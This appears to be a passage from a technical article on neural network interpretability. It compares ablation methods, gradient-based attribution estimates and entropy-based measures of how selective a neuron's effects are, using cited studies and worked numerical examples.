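*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* points out that zero has no special meaning in most networks, so it repeats its main experiments with the mean. Zeroing can also do damage unrelated to the task. In a language model, all components read from and add to the same vector, so deleting even an irrelevant one can give later components unusual inputs. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) gives this explanation for why a reduced model had to keep more components to perform well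 when the rest were zeroed than when they were replaced with averages.

*Mean ablation* shows how much the output depends on the neuron's departures from its average. It has two weaknesses. The mean depends on the inputs used to compute it, so a mean taken only over photographs of bedrooms still contains the information that the image is a bedroom. The mean can also be a value that the neuron never takes. A neuron that is always either −1 or 1 has a mean of 0, and later layers may never have received a 0 from it in training.

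Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, found neurons with two peaks like this in a language model, though most had a single peak near zero. They proposed using the neuron's most common value instead. When they ablated a random half of the attention neurons in OPT 1.3B, a small language model, its accuracy at predicting the next token fell from 55% to 44.5% with the most common value, 42.4% with the mean and 41.8% with zero. Using values taken from random or machine-generated text lowered accuracy to between 26% and 30%. In an image model, the differences between the first three methods were not statistically significant.

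*Resampling* replaces the neuron's value with its value on another input. The neuron takes this value naturally, but the replacement can give later layers false information as well as remove correct information. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls these two sources of damage spoofing and deletion, respectively. In the table above, using the value from the other input has twice the effect of using the mean because later layers receive a value that indicates the opposite input.

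To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson search for the constant that does the least harm to the model's predictions. No replacement that ignores the input can do less harm on average, because a random replacement is a mixture of constants, and the average harm of a mixture can't be lower than the harm of its best member. They tested this on GPT-2 Small with sentences that mention two people and stop just before the name of the one who receives something. For the median component, the best constant did 11% of the harm of zeroing, 33% of the harm of replacing it with its mean and 18% of the harm of resampling. None of the four replacements carries information about the input, so most of the harm from the three standard methods was spoofing. The components were attention heads and whole blocks of neurons, so the percentages may differ for single neurons. In an effect matrix, the whole row should use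 the same constant, because choosing the best constant for each output separately would fill the row with results from different interventions.

Resampling is more precise when the two inputs differ in only one respect, as "The key near the cabinet" and "The keys near the cabinet" do. If resampling the neuron then changes the output, this shows that the neuron carries information about singular and plural. A neuron that carries only the topic of the sentence has the same value for both inputs, so resampling it has no effect even if the output depends on it.

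The measured effect also depends on the direction of the swap. Suppose an output is 1 only if both a neuron and the rest of the network carry a signal. Removing the neuron's signal from an input that has both lowers the output from 1 to 0, but adding it to an input that has neither does nothing, because the other signal is still missing. If either signal is enough on its own, removing the neuron's signal does nothing, and adding it raises the output from 0 to 1. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) calls the difference between the two results, here the drop from removal minus the rise from addition, an interaction effect. It is 1 in the first case and −1 in the second.

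They prove a limit on this effect. The limit rises with how far the swap moves the neuron, how far the change of input moves the rest of the network, and how sharply later layers curve in between. For GPT-2 Small, they ranked attention heads by the effect of removing and by the effect of adding. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.996 when the paired sentences differed only in singular and plural. The correlation was about 0.51 on two tasks with less similar pairs, and on one of those tasks it fell to 0.10 in GPT-2 XL. A report of resampled effects should therefore state which inputs the researchers paired and in which direction they swapped.

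### States the network never reaches by itself

Setting a neuron to a value it normally takes can still create a combination of values that doesn't occur naturally. Suppose the values of two neurons always lie within a circle of radius 1 centred on (0, 0), and that (1, 0) and (0, 1) both occur. Copying the first neuron's value from the first state into the second produces (1, 1), which is outside the circle. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses this example and proves that repeatedly swapping single values between natural states eventually produces a state outside the natural region, unless each neuron's range stays the same whatever the others do. The paper also examines three popular methods that alter many values at once, and all three put trained networks in states that differed measurably from natural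 ones.

Such a departure is harmless if it does not affect later layers. For example, if the next layer uses only the sign of a neuron's value, moving it from 2 to 50 changes nothing. The departure is harmful, or "pernicious" in the paper's terms, if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs.

Grant and colleagues construct a small network in which this happens. It has four input numbers and three units, and it outputs "class A" if the sum of the units' values is positive. The third unit adds the first two numbers, subtracts the other two, and gives zero if the result is negative. It gives zero on all the natural states. The researchers then take a class B state, (0, 0, 1, 0), and add the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). The third unit now gives 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 + 0.5 = 0.5, the other two give zero, and the network outputs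 "class A". This output comes entirely from a unit that plays no part in recognising class A naturally, so it doesn't prove that the network uses the average difference to recognise class A. In an extended version of the network, the same intervention produces the expected output in some contexts and a third class in others.

Whether this is a problem depends on the claim. If someone plans to delete a neuron permanently, the edited network will enter these states, so the measured effects are correct predictions, but they are misleading as evidence of how the unedited network works.

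An intervention's distance from natural states is a poor guide to whether it should be discarded. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, and switching them off showed which interventions had depended on them. The researchers ran 1.4 million interventions, each of which altered a whole vector rather than one neuron. On a task that required choosing "he" or "she", two common distance measures did worse than guessing at identifying the successful interventions that relied on a planted pathway.

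A better test restricts each later neuron to the range of values it takes on natural inputs with the same answer, then measures how much of the effect disappears. This test scored 0.82 to 1.00 (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. When each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unnatural, it scored only 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models.

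Liu and Chen also applied the test to unmodified models. In GPT-2 and Pythia, at most 0.8% of successful interventions relied on out-of-range neurons. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure reached about 30% for one method, which excludes the direction the model normally uses and then searches for another effective one. Simple swaps may therefore be fairly safe, but the low percentages don't prove this because the test can miss unnatural combinations.

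### Estimating effects from gradients

Running the network again for every neuron can be very slow. A neuron in a language model has a separate value at each position in the text. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that a 1,024-token prompt gives the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla 2.7 billion such values, each of which would need its own run.

A cheaper method uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when the neuron's value changes very slightly:

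effect ≈ (natural value − replacement value) × gradient

Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing a neuron's activation. If the replacement is zero, the estimate is activation times gradient. For each pair of inputs, the method needs two forward passes and one backward pass, which calculates the gradients for all neurons at once. However, each backward pass covers only one output, so it fills one column of the effect matrix, while a real intervention on one neuron fills a row. The method therefore saves a lot of time when there are thousands of neurons and ten outputs, but much less when there is an output for every word in the vocabulary.

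The estimate is exact if the output changes linearly between the two values. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) describes two ways it can be wrong otherwise. Suppose a neuron's value is 2 and a later unit outputs that value, capped at 1. A slight change in the neuron doesn't affect the output, so the gradient and the estimate are 0, even though zeroing the neuron lowers the output from 1 to 0. Now suppose the neuron's value is 1.1 and the later unit subtracts 1 and outputs the result, or 0 if the result is negative. The output is 0.1 and the gradient is 1, so the estimate is 1.1, eleven times the real effect.

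Their alternative, conductance, adds up gradients along a path. It starts from a baseline input, such as a black image, and moves towards the real input in small steps:

conductance = sum over steps of (change in the neuron's value × gradient at that step)

Conductance extends integrated gradients from the network's inputs to its neurons. In the example with the limit, the gradient is 1 as the neuron rises from 0 to 1 and 0 as it rises from 1 to 2, so the conductance is 1. In the other example, the conductance is 0.1. Both values match the effect of zeroing the neuron.

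A neuron's conductance doesn't generally match the effect of ablating it, because all the neurons in a layer change together along the path used to compute conductance. Suppose the output is the product of two neurons that both go from 0 to 1. Zeroing either one removes the whole output, so each ablation has an effect of 1. But each neuron has a conductance of only 0.5, because the conductances in a layer always add up to the total change in the output, which here is 1. Conductance is meant to divide up the credit for a prediction rather than to predict the effect of an ablation.

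This difference may help explain a result that seems to favour the simpler method. On 100 photographs, Dhamdhere and colleagues ablated, one at a time, the ten filters that each method ranked highest. They then compared each method's scores with the resulting drops in the raw score of the network's answer. The correlation was 0.92 for activation times gradient, 0.79 for conductance and 0.07 for activation alone. They warn that removing filters one at a time artificially favours activation times gradient because both measure the result of changing one filter. For an effect matrix, that result is what we want to measure. But each method was tested only on its own top ten filters, so the comparison isn't quite fair and doesn't show whether a method ranked important filters low.

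Kramár and colleagues studied these missed cases in language models. Some came from flat regions, as in the example with the limit, and others came from effects that cancel. Suppose a neuron raises an output by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, for a total effect of 1. If the gradient overestimates the second part by 10%, the estimate is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true effect. Kramár and colleagues reduce this problem by repeating the backward pass with one layer's contribution removed each time, so that the two parts don't cancel in every estimate.

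Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, estimate the error itself. If δ is the replacement value minus the natural value, then

change in output = gradient × δ + ½ × curvature × δ² + a remainder

Attribution patching estimates the effect of changing a neuron's value from only the first-order term of a Taylor expansion. Suppose the output is the square of the neuron's value, and we change that value from 3 to 0. The gradient is 6 and the curvature is 2, so the first-order term is −18 and the second-order term is 9. Their sum is −9, the true change. Dividing the size of the second-order term by the size of the first-order term gives a reliability score, here 0.5. The estimate is probably good if the score is near 0, but even its sign may be wrong if the score is near 1.

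The curvature must account for the whole of the later network. Zhang and Wang found that it differed from the curvature of the neuron's own activation function by factors of 2 to 66, and the two were almost uncorrelated. Computing the second term takes about three times as much computation as a single backward pass. Applying the correction in five small steps reduced the error by up to 82% in Llama-3.1-8B. *RelP* (2025) instead replaces the gradients with coefficients from a different rule for passing importance backwards, and reports closer agreement with real interventions for a similar amount of computation.

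Gradient estimates that are accurate in one model may be inaccurate in another. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared gradient estimates with real interventions in two models that control robots. The correlation was 0.95 in GR00T N1.7, but in π0.5 it was 0.09, which was not significantly different from zero. Kramár and colleagues recommend using gradients to rank the neurons and then intervening on those at the top. They also intervene on random groups of the remaining neurons to estimate how large any missed effects could be.

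### Signed and absolute averages

Under mean ablation, the neuron that alternates between 0 and 2 had effects of −8 and 8. Their average is 0, while their absolute values average 8. This cancellation isn't a coincidence. If an output is a weighted sum of neuron values, the effect of mean ablation on each input is

weight × (neuron's value − neuron's mean)

and differences from a mean always average to zero over the inputs that supplied the mean. A table of signed effects on logits could therefore show almost nothing for a neuron in the last layer, however large its weights. One remedy is to average over each kind of input separately, for example by measuring the effect on the logit for "4" only on images of fours. Another is to take absolute values before averaging, as Kramár and colleagues do with their gradient estimates.

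The signed average is the net change in the output over the whole set of inputs, which matters when deciding whether to delete the neuron. The absolute average measures how strongly the neuron moves the output in either direction. Dividing the size of the signed average by the absolute average shows how consistent the direction is, from 0 if the effects cancel completely to 1 if they all have the same sign. Random fluctuations don't cancel in the absolute average, so it can be positive even for a neuron with no real influence.

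### Selective on each input, or selective overall

The preference value can also miss selectivity that varies between inputs, even with absolute values. Suppose a neuron's effects on two outputs are (8, 0) for half the inputs and (0, 8) for the other half. The averages are (4, 4), so the preference value is 0, although the neuron affects only one output on any given input.

We can compute the preference value in two ways. For the *pooled* value, we average the absolute effects over inputs and then measure how concentrated the averages are. For the *per-input* value, we measure the concentration on each input and then average the results. Here the pooled value is 0 and the per-input value is 1.

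The difference between them has a simple formula. Let *p*ₓ be the neuron's shares on input *x*, *H* the entropy and *K* the number of outputs. If the neuron's impact is the same on every input, the pooled shares are the average of the per-input shares, which we can call *p̄*. Then

per-input value = 1 − (average of *H*(*p*ₓ)) / log *K*

pooled value = 1 − *H*(*p̄*) / log *K*

difference = [*H*(*p̄*) − average of *H*(*p*ₓ)] / log *K*

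The expression in square brackets is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how much distributions differ from one another. It is 0 if the shares are the same on every input. It can't be negative, because a mixture's entropy is never below the average entropy of the distributions in it. When impact is equal, the pooled value is therefore never higher than the per-input value.

Three rows from the invented table show how much the pooled value can leave out:

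| Average effects | Effects on individual inputs | Per-input value | Pooled value | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E: (4, 4, 0, 0) | the same on every input | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| E: (4, 4, 0, 0) | (8, 0, 0, 0) on half, (0, 8, 0, 0) on half | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| D: (5, 1, 1, 1) | (8, 0, 0, 0) on half, (2, 2, 2, 2) on half | 0.50 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| A: (2, 2, 2, 2) | the same on every input | 0 | 0 | 0 |
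| A: (2, 2, 2, 2) | 8 on a single output, a different one on each quarter | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Neuron A might affect everything a little, or it might have four specific effects in four different situations. Researchers should report both values, since the pooled value shows which outputs would get worse across the whole set of inputs, and the per-input value shows how many would change at once.

When impact varies between inputs, the per-input values need weighting. Suppose a neuron has effects (8, 0) on one input and (0.1, 0.1) on another. The plain average of the per-input values is 0.5, lower than the pooled value of about 0.90, because the second input counts as much as the first even though the neuron's effects on it are tiny. Weighting each input by its impact gives 0.98. The difference between this weighted average and the pooled value is again a Jensen-Shannon divergence, now weighted by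 impact.

Computing a value for each input also requires outputs that exist for every input. A digit classifier produces ten logits for each image, but an image of a four can only count towards the accuracy on fours. If we used per-digit accuracies as the outputs, any neuron that changed the answer would appear perfectly selective on that image.

### Where a neuron's impact comes from

Researchers often describe a neuron by looking at the few inputs that activate it most. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* tested in 2024 how much of a neuron's impact those inputs account for. The researchers zeroed each channel of ResNet-50, an image classifier, and measured the absolute impact on each image in a standard test set, using their combination of accuracy and loss. They then ordered the images by how strongly they activated the channel. These are the average shares of a channel's total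 impact:

| Images that activate the channel most | First layer | Last group of layers | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.2% (100 images) | 0.3% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Top 10% | 12% | 39% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 55% | 85% | 77% |

The top 100 images have almost eight times the impact of average ones, but there are so few of them that over 98% of the impact comes from other images. An explanation based only on the top images could leave out most of what a neuron does. One channel, for instance, responds most strongly to snow and skiing and more weakly to dog-like animals.

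Zeroing a channel may exaggerate how evenly its impact is spread across images. A channel with a positive average contributes something on nearly every image, like the neuron that is always at 1, and zeroing removes this constant contribution along with the information the channel carries about the image. Repeating the experiment with mean ablation would show how much of the impact on ordinary images comes from the constant contribution.

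*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (Kniazev and Fijalkow, 2026) found a much more concentrated pattern in an eight-layer, language-model-style network trained to solve Sudoku puzzles one placement at a time. The network has 729 outputs, one for each digit in each cell, and it solved 97.5% of new puzzles. Kniazev and Fijalkow found 91 neurons in the last layer that each fire when one particular cell has only one possible digit left. Of the 81 cells, 71 have one such neuron and ten have two.

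They tested these neurons on 1,000 boards on which two cells each had one possible digit left. On each board, the network was about to fill one of these cells, and they set that cell's neuron or neurons to their mean. The logit of the correct digit in that cell fell by 11.4 and its probability by 0.59, while the logit of the correct digit in the other cell rose by 0.66. The other cell is a good control because both measurements come from the same run, and both logits should have fallen if the ablation had damaged the network as a whole.

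With these two logits as the columns, the preference value is about 0.70. The neurons would look much less selective if measured in probabilities, because most of the probability that the first cell loses goes to the second. The output weights also show that each neuron raises the logits of all nine digits for its cell almost equally. The neuron is therefore selective for a cell but not for a digit, and earlier layers have usually already ranked the right digit above the others. Mean-ablating three middle-layer attention heads gave a similar contrast on a larger scale. Each head helps rule out digits that already appear in one region of the board, and ablating it raised the logits of illegal placements there by 0.94 to 1.69, while slightly lowering them in a comparison region.

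The choice of boards affects the size of these numbers. Kniazev and Fijalkow tested each neuron only on boards where its cell was ready to be filled, which is when it fires. The neuron doesn't fire on most other boards, so averaging over all boards would give it a much smaller impact score. The "own cell" and "other cell" figures also combine many neurons, so they describe a typical neuron and could miss a few that are less selective.

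## Computing the impact score and the preference value

Averaging over inputs gives each neuron a single row of effects, such as (5, 1, 1, 1) for neuron D in the invented table. Researchers compute the impact score and preference value from this row in several ways, and these can rank the same neurons differently.

### How much the neuron matters

The simplest impact score adds up the absolute effects, where *e*ᵢⱼ is the effect of neuron *i* on output *j*:

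impact of neuron *i* = Σⱼ |*e*ᵢⱼ|

For neurons A to E, the absolute effects sum to 8, 8, 0.08, 8 and 8. Dividing each sum by the number of outputs, *K*, gives the mean absolute effect, which doesn't grow just because the table has more columns.

Taking absolute values prevents gains on some outputs from cancelling losses on others, as they do in the drop in overall accuracy.

The root mean square (RMS) is another common choice:

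RMS effect = √(Σⱼ *e*ᵢⱼ² / *K*)

Squaring gives large effects more weight, so for a given sum, the RMS is highest when the whole effect is on one output. The RMS is 4 for B and only 2 for A. This makes it poorly suited to use alongside a preference value, because it already depends on how concentrated the effect is.

For a network that outputs probabilities, a researcher can also measure impact by the change in loss or by the divergence between the two output distributions. If *p* is the distribution with the neuron intact and *q* the distribution without it, the KL divergence is

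divergence = Σⱼ *p*ⱼ ln(*p*ⱼ / *q*ⱼ)

To compare the measures, suppose that the effects in the invented table are effects on logits, and that without the neuron all four logits are 0, so that each output has a probability of 0.25:

| Neuron | Sum of absolute effects | RMS effect | Rise in loss on removal, right answer is output 1 | Rise in loss on removal, right answer is output 3 | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
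| A | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 4 | 1.39 | −6.61 | 1.38 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.06 | −0.02 | 0.0006 |
| D | 8 | 2.65 | 1.33 | −2.67 | 1.12 |
| E | 8 | 2.83 | 0.67 | −3.33 | 0.60 |

The change in loss depends only on the probability of the right answer. Removing B raises the loss when output 1 is right and lowers it a lot when output 3 is right. The sign of the change is useful for deciding whether to delete a neuron. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* keeps the sign, with positive values for neurons that improve the predictions.

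The divergence can be computed without a right answer, and it is zero for A, which adds the same amount to every logit. In this example, the network without the neuron gives each output a probability of 0.25, so the divergence can't exceed ln 4, or about 1.39, and B's is close to that limit. D changes the differences between logits by half as much as B, yet its divergence is only about a fifth lower. Small effects give very small divergences, because the divergence is then roughly half the probability-weighted variance of the logit effects. C's effect is 100 times smaller than B's, but its divergence is about 2,200 times smaller.

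Methods also differ in which outputs they count. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) splits a language model's written reasoning into steps, deletes steps and measures how the log probability of the later steps changes. An earlier method, Thought Anchors, uses the KL divergence at each position, so it also counts changes to words that the model could have written but didn't. To compare the methods, Wei and colleagues deleted the steps that each ranked highest and recorded how far the log probability of later steps fell. On a set of school mathematics problems, their method scored 231 for one model and the best version of Thought Anchors scored 196. The comparison favours their method because the test uses the same quantity that the method measures. A test of how far the model's whole distribution moves might give a different result.

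Zhou and colleagues summarize each unit in their place classifier by the drop in overall accuracy and the largest drop in any one class. If the invented effects were drops in accuracy, A would score 2 on both, and B would score 2 and 8. The largest drop shows that B strongly affects at least one class, but not whether the rest of its effect falls on one other class or on many.

The sum of absolute effects is a good default when it is reported with a preference value, because it doesn't depend on how the effects are divided among the outputs. For logits, the sum should be computed after the correction for constant shifts described earlier. Otherwise, A will appear as important as B.

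### How concentrated the effects are

The preference value starts from each output's share of the neuron's impact:

*p*ᵢⱼ = |*e*ᵢⱼ| / Σₖ |*e*ᵢₖ|

The shares in a row add up to 1, so we can compute their entropy as if they were probabilities:

*H*ᵢ = −Σⱼ *p*ᵢⱼ log *p*ᵢⱼ

Outputs with a share of zero add nothing to the sum. Entropy is 0 when one output has the whole impact and reaches its maximum, log *K*, when all *K* outputs have equal shares. Dividing by that maximum and subtracting from 1 gives

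preference value = 1 − *H*ᵢ / log *K*

The base of the logarithm doesn't affect the result, as long as both logarithms use the same base. With base 2, the unit is the bit, and the maximum for four outputs is log₂ 4 = 2 bits.

For neuron D, the shares are 5/8 = 0.625 and three times 1/8 = 0.125. Since −log₂ 0.625 = 0.678 and −log₂ 0.125 = 3,

*H* = 0.625 × 0.678 + 3 × 0.125 × 3 = 0.424 + 1.125 = 1.549 bits

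preference value = 1 − 1.549/2 = 0.23

The other rows are easier:

| Neuron | Effects | Impact | Shares | Entropy (bits) | Preference value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 2, 2, 2) | 8 | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 2 | 0 |
| B | (8, 0, 0, 0) | 8 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| C | (0.08, 0, 0, 0) | 0.08 | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |
| D | (5, 1, 1, 1) | 8 | 0.625, 0.125, 0.125, 0.125 | 1.55 | 0.23 |
| E | (4, 4, 0, 0) | 8 | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

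A preference value is of little use without the impact score. C's preference value is as high as B's, but removing C changes output 1 by 0.08, compared with 8 for B. A list of the "most selective" neurons sorted by preference value alone could consist largely of neurons like C, whose tiny effects may be mostly noise. A neuron with no effects has no preference value, because computing its shares would mean dividing by zero.

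More surprisingly, D has less than half of E's preference value, even though D's largest share is 62.5% and E's is 50%. This is because D's three small shares make up 37.5% of its impact but contribute 1.125 of its 1.549 bits of entropy, or 73%. Entropy depends on the whole row, so a neuron with one dominant output can still score low if the rest of its influence is spread across many others.

Some researchers report the entropy itself, so a *low* number means a selective neuron. *TopK Language Models* (2025), for example, reports a measure called token entropy, computed from a neuron's activations on different tokens. Raw entropy also depends on the base of the logarithm, so E has an entropy of 1 in base 2 (bits) but 0.69 with the natural logarithm. Ecologists call *H* / log *K* "evenness" and use it to measure how equally a habitat's animals are divided among species. Information theorists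 call 1 − *H* / log *K* "redundancy".

The token entropy formula adds up the neuron's activations for each token and divides by the length of the whole text, instead of by the number of times that token occurs. Common tokens therefore get larger values even if the neuron fires equally strongly everywhere, so such a neuron may not reach the maximum entropy. In a text with only two distinct tokens, one of which makes up 90% of it, a neuron with constant activation would have an entropy of 0.47 bits instead of the maximum of 1, and would look fairly selective.

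One way to deal with this is to compare the neuron with a baseline other than an even spread. *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026) studies language models that send each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. Its specialization score compares the distribution of one expert's tokens across topics or other clusters with the distribution for the whole layer. The score is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two distributions, which is 1 if they share no clusters.

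When applied to effects, this score measures how unusual a neuron is in its layer, which the preference value does not. In the invented table, output 1 receives 59% of the effects, output 2 receives 22%, and outputs 3 and 4 receive 9% each. Measured against those percentages, B and C score 0.24, E scores 0.14, A scores 0.11 and D scores 0.01. Neuron A, which affects every output equally, now scores higher than D because D's shares are closer to the table's average. If every neuron affected only output 1, all of them would score 0, although each would have a preference value of 1.

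### When the measures disagree about D and E

In 2000, Aharonov-Barki and colleagues proposed indices that use the standard deviation instead of entropy. Their localization index divides a column's standard deviation by its largest possible value, which is √((*N* − 1)/*N*²) for *N* neurons whose absolute contributions add up to 1.

They define a neuron's specialization in the same spirit, by how far its row deviates from an even one. Using the same formula on a row of *K* shares gives

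specialization of neuron *i* = standard deviation of (*p*ᵢ₁, …, *p*ᵢₖ) / √((*K* − 1)/*K*²)

where the shares run over all *K* outputs. D's shares have a standard deviation of 0.217 and the maximum for four outputs is 0.433, so D scores 0.50. E scores 0.58. The difference is much smaller than with entropy, but the order is the same.

The largest share reverses this order, giving 0.625 for D and 0.50 for E. It is also the easiest measure to explain, since it is the fraction of the neuron's impact that falls on its main output.

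The effective number of outputs converts concentration back into a count. It is the number of equally affected outputs that would give the same concentration, and there are two common versions:

effective number from entropy = 2^*H* (with *H* in bits)

effective number from squared shares = 1 / Σⱼ *p*ᵢⱼ²

E has an effective number of 2 in both versions, as it should. D has 2.93 from entropy and 2.29 from squared shares. Squaring shrinks D's small shares from 0.125 to 0.016, so they count for less. Using only the largest share goes further and gives 1/0.625 = 1.6 for D, which is below E's 2.

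| Measure | A | B and C | D | E | More concentrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference value | 0 | 1 | 0.23 | 0.50 | E |
| Specialization | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.58 | E |
| Effective number from entropy | 4 | 1 | 2.93 | 2 | E |
| Effective number from squared shares | 4 | 1 | 2.29 | 2 | E |
| Largest share | 0.25 | 1 | 0.625 | 0.50 | D |

The right measure depends on the purpose. An engineer who plans to remove a neuron and must retest every output that changes should prefer a measure based on entropy. Removing E changes two outputs, while removing D changes four. Someone who wants to weaken output 1 with the least total change elsewhere should use the largest share, because 37.5% of D's impact falls on other outputs, compared with 50% of E's. The sum of squared shares, Σ*p*², is the chance that two randomly chosen units of a neuron's impact fall on the same output, which is 44% for D and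 50% for E.

The effective number from entropy contains the same information as the preference value, since

preference value = 1 − log(effective number) / log *K*

It is often easier to interpret: "about three of four outputs" describes D better than 0.23 does.

### The same formula in disentanglement research

Researchers who study disentangled representations had used this formula for years on a different kind of table. They train networks to compress an image into a short list of numbers, and want each number to track one property of the scene, such as an object's colour or the angle of view. In *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, Eastwood and Williams (2018) proposed scoring such a list on disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. The three scores became known as DCI.

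Eastwood and Williams train a separate predictor for each property of the scene, using the network's units as input, and record each unit's importance to each prediction in a matrix, with a row for each unit and a column for each property. Unit *i*'s disentanglement is 1 − *H* / log *K* for its row, which is the preference value. Completeness is the same calculation for a column, and measures how far a property depends on a single unit, as the localization index does for a task. Informativeness is the predictors' error.

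The formula is the same, but the entries measure how useful a unit is for working out what was in the input, not the unit's effects. Disentanglement is therefore closer to response selectivity than to effect selectivity. The entries also depend on the predictor. Eastwood and Williams tested four models on computer-generated images of a teapot with five known properties: two viewing angles and the amounts of red, green and blue. For principal component analysis, a standard statistical method of compression, disentanglement was 0.29 with linear predictors and 0.50 with random forests, which combine many decision trees. For the best model, it was 0.75 and 0.91.

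To score a whole list of units, Eastwood and Williams average the units' scores, weighted by each unit's share of the total importance. This keeps units that are useless for every prediction from affecting the result. In the invented table, the plain average of the five preference values is 0.55. Weighting by impact gives

(8 × 0 + 8 × 1 + 0.08 × 1 + 8 × 0.23 + 8 × 0.50) / 32.08 = 0.43

because C, with a perfect score and almost no impact, no longer counts as much as the others.

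*Evaluating Disentanglement of Structured Representations* (Dang-Nhu, 2021) gives a more principled reason for these weights. Suppose we pick one unit of effect at random from the whole table. The weighted average of the row entropies is the conditional entropy, which measures how uncertain we are about which output the effect falls on once we know which neuron it came from.

Completeness in the invented table is 0.19 for output 1, which depends on all five neurons, and 0.60 for output 3, which depends on only two. A low value isn't always a fault. Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Disentanglement*, point out that it can be better to store an angle as two numbers, its sine and cosine, because a single number jumps when the angle passes 360 degrees. When they tested such a representation using random forests, it scored 1.0 for disentanglement and 0.7 for completeness.

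A layer's average score can still be high when some of its units are mixed. *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (Sepliarskaia, Kiseleva and de Rijke, 2019) gives an example with two units, whose importances for two properties are (1, 0) and (0.01, 0.09). The weak unit scores only 0.53, but it has just 9% of the total importance, so the overall score is a high 0.957 even though the second property is barely represented. *An Empirical Study on Disentanglement of Negative-free Contrastive Learning* (2022) constructs an example in which the expected score rises from 0.31 with three units to 0.999 with 1,000, even though the representation remains entangled. A layer's average is therefore a poor substitute for listing each neuron's impact and preference value.

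*DCI-ES* (Eastwood, Nicolicioiu et al., 2022) extends the framework. It proves that if disentanglement and completeness are both 1, and there are as many units as properties, each unit corresponds to exactly one property. It also adds two scores for the whole representation. *Explicitness* measures how simple a predictor can be and still extract the information, and *size* is the number of properties divided by the number of units. Explicitness matters because a low disentanglement score doesn't mean that information is missing. If every unit is an equal mixture of all the properties, disentanglement is 0, but a linear predictor may still recover every property perfectly.

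Eastwood and colleagues' version also works with any kind of predictor. It can measure a unit's importance with Shapley values, which average what the unit adds to the prediction over all the orders in which units could be included. They suggest averaging the absolute values of these contributions so that positive and negative ones don't cancel.

DCI-ES scales each column to add up to 1 before computing the rows' scores, which can change the scores a great deal. In the invented table, the effects on output 1 add up to 19.08 and those on output 3 add up to 3. After scaling, D's row becomes (0.26, 0.14, 0.33, 0.33). Its preference value falls from 0.23 to 0.03, and its main outputs are now 3 and 4. A's preference value rises from 0 to 0.13. Scaling is appropriate if we want to know how much of each output's total dependence is on a given neuron, but not if we want to know which outputs change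 most when we remove that neuron.

Wei and colleagues apply normalised entropy to a matrix of causal effects like the one in this article's running example, except that the rows and columns are both steps of written reasoning. They compute a step's influence as the mean absolute effect in its row, which is an impact score. They compute concentration from the columns and report *H* / log *K* without subtracting it from 1. A low value means that a step depends on only a few earlier steps, which indicates localization rather than selectivity.

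### One large share and many small ones

Sepliarskaia and colleagues also object to using entropy. They argue that a unit should score high if it reflects one property well and all the others equally poorly, but that entropy is large when the small shares are even, which lowers the score. In their example, a unit with a share of 0.8 for one property and 0.02 for each of ten others scores 0.60.

The effect is stronger for a neuron with half of its impact on one output and the other half spread evenly over the rest. Its entropy has two parts: 1 bit for the split between the main output and the others, and half of log₂(*K* − 1) for the spread among the others. So

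preference value = 1 − (1 + ½ log₂(*K* − 1)) / log₂ *K*

| Number of outputs | Preference value | Effective number from entropy | Effective number from squared shares | Largest share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 11 | 0.23 | 6.3 | 3.6 | 0.5 |
| 50,000 | 0.44 | 447 | 4.0 | 0.5 |

With two outputs, the impact is evenly split, so a score of 0 is clearly right. With 50,000 outputs, the main output still has half of the impact, which is 25,000 times an even share, so a score of 0.44 seems low. The score stays below 0.5 however many outputs we add. The effective number of outputs, calculated from entropy, is 447, which makes the neuron look even less selective, although each output other than the main one has only about 0.001% of the impact.

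Whether the objection holds depends partly on what the score is for. If the remaining 0.2 for the unit with a share of 0.8 falls on a single property instead of ten, its score rises from 0.60 to 0.79. The score should rise if we want to know how many outputs will change when we remove the neuron, because only two are affected instead of eleven, but the rise is a defect if we want to know whether the neuron has one main output, because that output's share is 0.8 in both cases. Dang-Nhu also notes that scores tend to lie close to 0 because the scale is logarithmic, so 0.5 can be a decent result.

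The objection has most force for rows that cover a language model's whole vocabulary, where, as we saw earlier, tiny effects add up.

One of several proposed replacements, from Sepliarskaia and colleagues, subtracts the second-largest value in the row from the largest. Their values are mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another, but the method also works with shares. Their example scores 0.78, and the neuron with half its impact on one of 50,000 outputs scores 0.50.

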